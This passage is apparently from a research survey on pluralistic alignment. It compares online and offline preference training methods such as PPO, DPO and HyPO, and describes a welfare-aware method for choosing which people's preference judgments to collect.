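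The policy writes a list of perspectives followed by a summary. Each response then receives one reward with three parts:

- *Coverage*, with a weight of 1.5, is the share of reference perspectives that the list includes.
- *Uniqueness*, with a weight of 0.3, is the share of listed perspectives that remain after near-duplicates are merged.
- *Format* adds up to 0.2 for following the required layout, but near-duplicate lines cancel this part.

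A response that covers three of five reference perspectives and repeats itself once in a list of four would score about $1.5\times0.6+0.3\times0.75+0=1.125$, though in practice the first two parts of the score rise in steps. A sentence-similarity model matches each listed perspective to at most one reference. Without that limit, one vague sentence could count as covering several views. When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model without one-to-one matching, its average score on prompts with five references fell from 54.6 to 39.4.

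This score measures how strongly a response implies each reference perspective, according to a separate language model. On the full test set, Qwen3-8B scored 47.2 after training. Before training, it scored 21.0 with an ordinary prompt and 27.3 when explicitly asked for several perspectives. The trained 3-billion-parameter model scored 46.7, higher than the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS (34.0) and GPT-5.4 (39.2), which were both asked for several perspectives.

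The test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, which favours the trained models. On an outside benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.441, followed by the trained Qwen3-8B at 0.428, a trained 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 at 0.424 and GPT-OSS at 0.421. Training still improved Qwen3-8B's score on this benchmark, from 0.337 when it was asked for several views without training.

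The uniqueness reward mainly prevents padding. Without it, responses kept getting longer during training, but coverage was almost the same. Giving it as much weight as coverage reduced the score on prompts with five references from 54.6 to 43.7.

The "human" reference perspectives are machine-written, then reviewed by people. Every reference counts equally, whether 2% or 60% of people hold it. Adding those shares to a response would require the same survey data as matching the distribution.

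## Why much of the training has been online

When Huang and colleagues introduced POPE in September 2025, they described earlier work on pluralistic preferences as typically focused on an online setting. But of the three methods they cited, only Li and colleagues' trains a policy on its own responses, by combining the Distributional Preference Reward Model with PPO. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model but did not train a policy with it. They scored stored pairs of responses and predicted what RLHF would do with those scores, and their theorem about the Borda count applies to "reinforcement learning or another optimization technique". Yao and colleagues trained GDPO on fixed pairs.

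The description fits even less well if "online" means collecting new human judgments. Huang and colleagues seem to have meant this, because they contrast POPE with reinforcement learning from votes that people cast on new responses. None of the three cited works trains a model this way.

The table applies the same check to more of the methods. "Own" means the current policy generates the responses it learns from, and "stored" means they come from a fixed dataset.

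| Method | Responses | Judgments | What training optimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning, 2023 | No policy trained | Collected beforehand, partly by GPT-3.5 | Fit of the reward model to comparisons |
| Distributional Preference Reward Model, 2024 | Own | Simulated beforehand | Average predicted rating |
| Chakraborty and colleagues' max-min training, 2024 | Own | Simulated beforehand | Reward of the worst-off type |
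| Xiao and colleagues' preference matching, 2024 | Own | Collected beforehand | Reward plus entropy |
| Group Robust Preference Optimization, 2024 | Stored | Collected beforehand | DPO loss of the worst group |
| Chidambaram and colleagues' regret method, 2024 | Stored, with some samples to set weights | Simulated beforehand | Largest regret of any type |
| Group Distributional Preference Optimization, 2024 | Stored | Surveys and ratings from beforehand | Match to shares of beliefs, plus DPO given a belief |
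| Slocum and colleagues' entropy method, 2025 | Stored | Collected beforehand | Reward with a separate weight on entropy |
| POPE, 2025 | Stored | Votes from beforehand | Votes plus entropy |
| MixDPO, 2026 | Stored | Collected beforehand | Fit to choices of varying strength |
| Arabi and colleagues' per-response reward, 2026 | Own | None, since the prompt states the target | Match to stated probabilities |
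| Ma and colleagues' survey simulation, 2026 | Own | Survey answers from beforehand | Match to groups' answers and to each respondent's |
| Personalized GRPO, 2026 | Own | Users' past behaviour and reference texts | Reward relative to the user's cluster |
| Overton pluralistic reinforcement learning, 2026 | Own | People reviewed reference views beforehand | Number of views covered |

Of the thirteen methods that train a policy, seven are online, using the policy's own responses, and six are offline, using stored ones. The online methods come from 2024, when they used PPO, and 2026, when they used versions of GRPO. Most of the new methods in between were offline. No method in the table collected new human judgments while the policy was training.

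Fourteen methods are only a sample of the literature. Wu and Bodhwani identified 70 works on or near pluralistic alignment by October 2026, but they sort methods by where information about preferences enters the system, not by whether training is online. Some of these methods only change the prompt, without training the model, so they are neither online nor offline. It is fair to say that much of the training has been online, but saying "most" would require a count that nobody has published.

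### The reasons researchers gave

Li and colleagues wrote that they stayed with RLHF because evidence suggests that reinforcement learning is crucial for performance. Their only citation for this is a 2020 study of on-policy actor-critic methods, the family that includes PPO. DPO appeared three years later, so the study could not have compared it with PPO. Their own experiments don't test the belief either, because they trained every version with PPO and changed only the reward model.

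There was also a practical reason to keep PPO, though Li and colleagues do not state it explicitly. PPO accepts any reward model that gives one number per response, so a team with a better reward model could put it into existing code, average its output and change nothing else. DPO has no separate reward model to replace, so a prediction over six rating categories has no obvious place in it. A developer would first have to use the predictions to relabel stored pairs.

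Yao and colleagues said they moved away from this procedure because RLHF requires a lot of computation and because it was unclear whether a policy trained with it would learn the reward model's distribution. That doubt was justified, since the policy receives only an average, and a small $\beta$ then exaggerates any lead one response has over another.

Huang and colleagues objected instead that people's answers to open-ended questions vary in length, style and content, and that having annotators judge or standardise them in real time is expensive. This is a good argument against live annotation, but not against PPO with a fixed reward model, which needs no annotators once training starts. The computation that worried Yao and colleagues would still be needed even if human judgments were free.

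Some of the 2026 methods train online because their target is a set of proportions, which can't be measured from a single response. To reward the policy for matching those proportions, Arabi and colleagues and Ma and colleagues had to count answers across many of the policy's own samples. Personalized GRPO and Overton pluralistic reinforcement learning score responses one at a time, so this reason doesn't apply to them.

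### What responses from the current policy add

Some work outside the pluralistic literature does support the belief that online training performs better. Tang and colleagues trained policies online and offline with the same loss, which pulls the policy's margin between winner and loser towards a fixed value. They used four datasets: summaries, chatbot comparisons from Chatbot Arena, and the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of Anthropic's data.

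The team trained a model with 11 billion parameters on the original human comparisons, then used it in place of the annotators to relabel the dataset and to judge the final policies on 2,048 prompts. The policies and the preference model that picked winners during online training each had 770 million parameters. The team tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for offline training, but used one fixed setting for online training.

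In both cases, the policy's win rate first rose and then fell as it moved away from the reference model. The fall is due to over-optimisation, in which the policy gets better at satisfying its training signal but worse by the judge's standard. Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the reference model. The difference in peaks was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets.

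The team then tested possible explanations, including that online training covers a wider range of responses. They saved every pair that an online run had generated, along with its label, and used the pairs for offline training. Training on them in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. Training on them in random order did little better than training on the ordinary offline dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came much closer to the online result. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm. On the other three datasets, the advantage of online training came from generating each pair with a policy close to the current one.

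Offline training improved the policy only slightly over its starting point, even on pairs of responses from the final online policies, which had high win rates. The 11-billion-parameter model labeled these pairs. Offline training worked better on responses that resembled those of the starting policy, which online training samples from in its first steps.

Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, reached a different conclusion about iterative DPO, which alternates between generating responses and training on them. In controlled experiments, Zhang found that the explicit preference model that labels the new responses is a key factor in iterative DPO's advantage. If that is right, developers could get much of the benefit offline. Zhang proposes training a preference model on the stored data, then training the policy to reproduce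 that model's probabilities, which are less noisy than hard labels.

The two explanations are partly compatible, but the results on the shuffled data suggest that the preference model is not the whole explanation. A preference model had labelled those pairs too, and training on them offline still fell short on three of four datasets. Tang and colleagues also found that online policies wrote better responses than offline policies, even though they ranked less than 50% of the stored pairs correctly and the offline policies ranked 60% to 70% correctly. The earlier finding by Shirali and colleagues, that a separate reward model ranks responses far more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, therefore does not show which of the two would lead to the better policy.

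### Samples that nobody judges

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains mathematically one way offline training can go wrong. The DPO loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, so probability can shift to responses outside it.

Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B half the time each and never gives C, and annotators value A and B equally. The best policy is then the reference model itself. But a policy that gives A 30% of the time, B 30% and C 40% has the same DPO loss on pairs of A and B as the reference model, because the loss depends on the ratio between A and B, which hasn't changed. With $\beta=0.1$, this policy's implicit rewards for A and B are each off by only about 0.05. Yet 40% of the time it gives a response that nobody has judged, and its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

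PPO prevents this by computing the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. As soon as the policy produces C, the penalty applies. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the best policy under the penalised objective satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{2R}{\beta}.$$

Song and colleagues use this to derive a guarantee for PPO that needs weaker assumptions about the data than DPO does. DPO needs global coverage, which means that every policy it could learn must give each response at most a fixed multiple of that response's probability under the reference model. For PPO, this must hold only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. The multiple can still be exponentially large, as they acknowledge, so the guarantee may be weak in practice.

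They used this analysis to design Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which trains on stored pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples. HyPO needs no preference labels or reward model scores for these samples. The table gives the results on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge and three training runs per setting.

| | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | 42.2% | 46.4% |
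| Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| KL divergence, 1.4 billion parameters | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| KL divergence, 2.8 billion parameters | 69.0 | 49.0 |

The smaller model's win rates had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points across runs, so its gain is uncertain. The fall in KL divergence is much clearer. In the general chat experiment, which started from Llama 3 8B, DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. HyPO's win rate on summaries was still lower than earlier work had reported for PPO.

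So part of the benefit of online training comes from unjudged samples. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses such samples in another way. It takes the direction of each update from stored pairs with weak preferences, and its online version uses the current policy's responses only to set the update's size.

When annotators disagree, the extra KL penalty has a drawback, because it also keeps the policy closer to the reference model's proportions, which differ from the annotators'.

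### Comparisons that assume one set of preferences

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves that when coverage is poor, an offline learner that samples only from the starting model can need exponentially more data than an on-policy one. The on-policy learner gains because a better policy produces better responses to compare, and those comparisons improve the policy further. But this learner collects new preference judgments as well as new responses after each update, whereas PPO with a fixed reward model gets only new responses.

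None of these comparisons varied how much annotators disagreed. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, one model supplied the preferences and judged the results. The theory in Song and colleagues assumes a single reward function and choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The theory of on-policy preference learning also assumes the Bradley-Terry model. Tang and colleagues suggest studying how the gap depends on the nature of the dataset, which could include its level of disagreement.

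A high win rate can conceal the loss of a minority view. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and a judge always picks the more popular one. The baseline policy gives A 60% of the time. A policy that does the same wins half its comparisons with the baseline, counting ties as half a win. A policy that always gives A wins 70%, so preference collapse raises the win rate by 20 points. If online training optimises such a judge's preferences more effectively than offline training does, it may win more comparisons partly by dropping the responses that a minority prefers.

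Online sampling can also make a rare opinion harder to recover. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), an overview of training methods, points out that online preference optimisation can improve only the responses that are sampled from the model, so it does not by itself solve the problem of desirable responses that the model rarely produces. A minority's view could fade from the samples, as the rare categories did for Kulkarni and colleagues, whereas training on stored pairs would keep showing it to the model. The general advantage of online training could therefore shrink or reverse when the goal is to preserve disagreement, but nobody has run the experiment that would show which.

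### Why new judgments are rare

An online run needs far more judgments than people can readily supply. The standard run in Tang and colleagues' study used 4,000 updates with 32 pairs each, or 128,000 pairs, and a preference model labelled them all. Collecting even one human judgment per pair would be a large annotation project, and it would not show how much people disagreed about each pair. With 25 judgments per pair, the number Jiang and colleagues collected to measure disagreement, the run would need 3.2 million judgments.

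Distributional training needs several opinions on the same response, so its demand for judgments is especially hard to meet. Earlier projects that collected new judgments between rounds, such as Anthropic's in 2022, used them to update one pooled preference model. Asghari and colleagues gathered a new batch after every update in their experiment, but they used a simulator instead of people.

Products with many users are an obvious alternative source of preference data. Li and colleagues designed their updater, which adds new ratings to a response's score distribution, with such products in mind. They expected that users with different backgrounds would often ask similar questions and disagree about the answers. Their paper includes a screenshot of OpenAI's interface for collecting users' preferences, but they had no access to such data and invited commercial partners to test the method.

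User feedback would reduce the cost of each judgment, but even a huge number of anonymous votes can't distinguish a lasting minority preference from a weak preference that everyone shares. Wu and Bodhwani also warn that engagement is not the same as endorsement, and that people can only choose among the responses they see.

The last of those warnings is the best argument for combining fresh responses with fresh judgments, because importance weights can't recover how much support an opinion has if no stored response expresses it. Wu and Bodhwani point out that training also can't correct for unrepresentative feedback.

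### Choosing whose judgments to collect

If developers can collect only some human judgments, they have to decide whom to ask. *Who Should We Listen to More?*, from October 2026, addresses this with Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA). It starts with a set of personas (individuals described by profiles) and a fixed pair of responses for every persona and prompt. A language model predicts which response each individual would choose. These predictions don't require asking anyone, but they are better for some individuals than for others. WAPA uses a limited number of queries to replace some of them with actual choices.

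The method scores how well the labels represent an individual as one minus the labels' average squared error. When the model gives response A a probability of 0.7, the squared error is 0.09 if the person chooses A and 0.49 if they choose B. Once the developers have asked the person which response they prefer, the error counts as zero.

Since the errors are unknown before anyone has asked, WAPA estimates them from the predictions of several other language models. If $\hat p$ is the original prediction and $\hat\mu$ is the average of the others, the expected error is

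$$s=\hat\mu(1-\hat p)^2+(1-\hat\mu)\hat p^2.$$

If the original model gives A a probability of 0.9 and the others average 0.3, $s$ is 0.57. If every model gives A a probability of 0.5, $s$ is 0.25. The method therefore queries cases where the original model is confident and the others disagree with it before cases where every model is uncertain.

A welfare function then decides how to weigh improvements for different people. The value of a query to person $i$ is approximately

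$$\frac{s}{M}\,w_i\,(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1},$$

where $M$ is the number of prompts, $U_i$ is the current quality of that person's labels, $w_i$ is a weight chosen by the developers and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. At $\rho=1$, only the size of the improvement and the weight matter. Lower values favour people whom the model predicts badly. The researchers' main alternative used $\rho=-5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. With those settings, the same improvement counts about 2.5 times as much for someone with a label quality of 0.7 as for someone with 0.9. Developers can also raise $w_i$ for people who matter most to an application, such as students who want guidance in a tutoring program.

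Choosing the most valuable query at each step provably maximises the estimated welfare for a given budget. However, maximising average quality can leave one group below an acceptable standard even when the budget would have allowed every group to meet its own. With suitable weights, an allocation that satisfies all the groups becomes optimal.

WAPA selects queries step by step, but it is offline in both senses. The response pairs are fixed, so the policy generates nothing. After each selection, WAPA updates, without seeing the answer, its estimate of how well it represents the person, because it picks the whole batch of queries before any label arrives. The policy then trains with DPO on the actual choices for the queried pairs and on the predicted probabilities, as soft labels, for the rest.

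In the experiments, Qwen3-4B made the original predictions and three larger models estimated the error. The budget covered 20% of the comparisons, and a random 10% of personas formed the priority group. The researchers trained policies on four collections of role-played personas. With the version that favoured the priority group and poorly predicted personas, the policies closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive quality between training only on model-generated labels and training only on true labels. They also predicted preferences better than policies trained on randomly chosen queries with the same budget, including for personas not in the training data.

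The "true" preferences in these collections are synthetic, so the result shows that WAPA can allocate queries well but not that it would represent real people. The researchers also used survey answers from four regions, but only to test query selection. They measured how well a policy predicts each individual's choices, not how often it produces each kind of response.

The quality measure also treats a single answer as a complete description of a person's preference. If someone would choose A half the time, a predicted probability of 0.5 is already a perfect soft label, but WAPA assigns it an expected error of 0.25. A query replaces that label with a 0 or 1, which describes the person less accurately yet receives a perfect score. Asking the same person twice could reveal the inconsistency, but the measure gives the second question no value.
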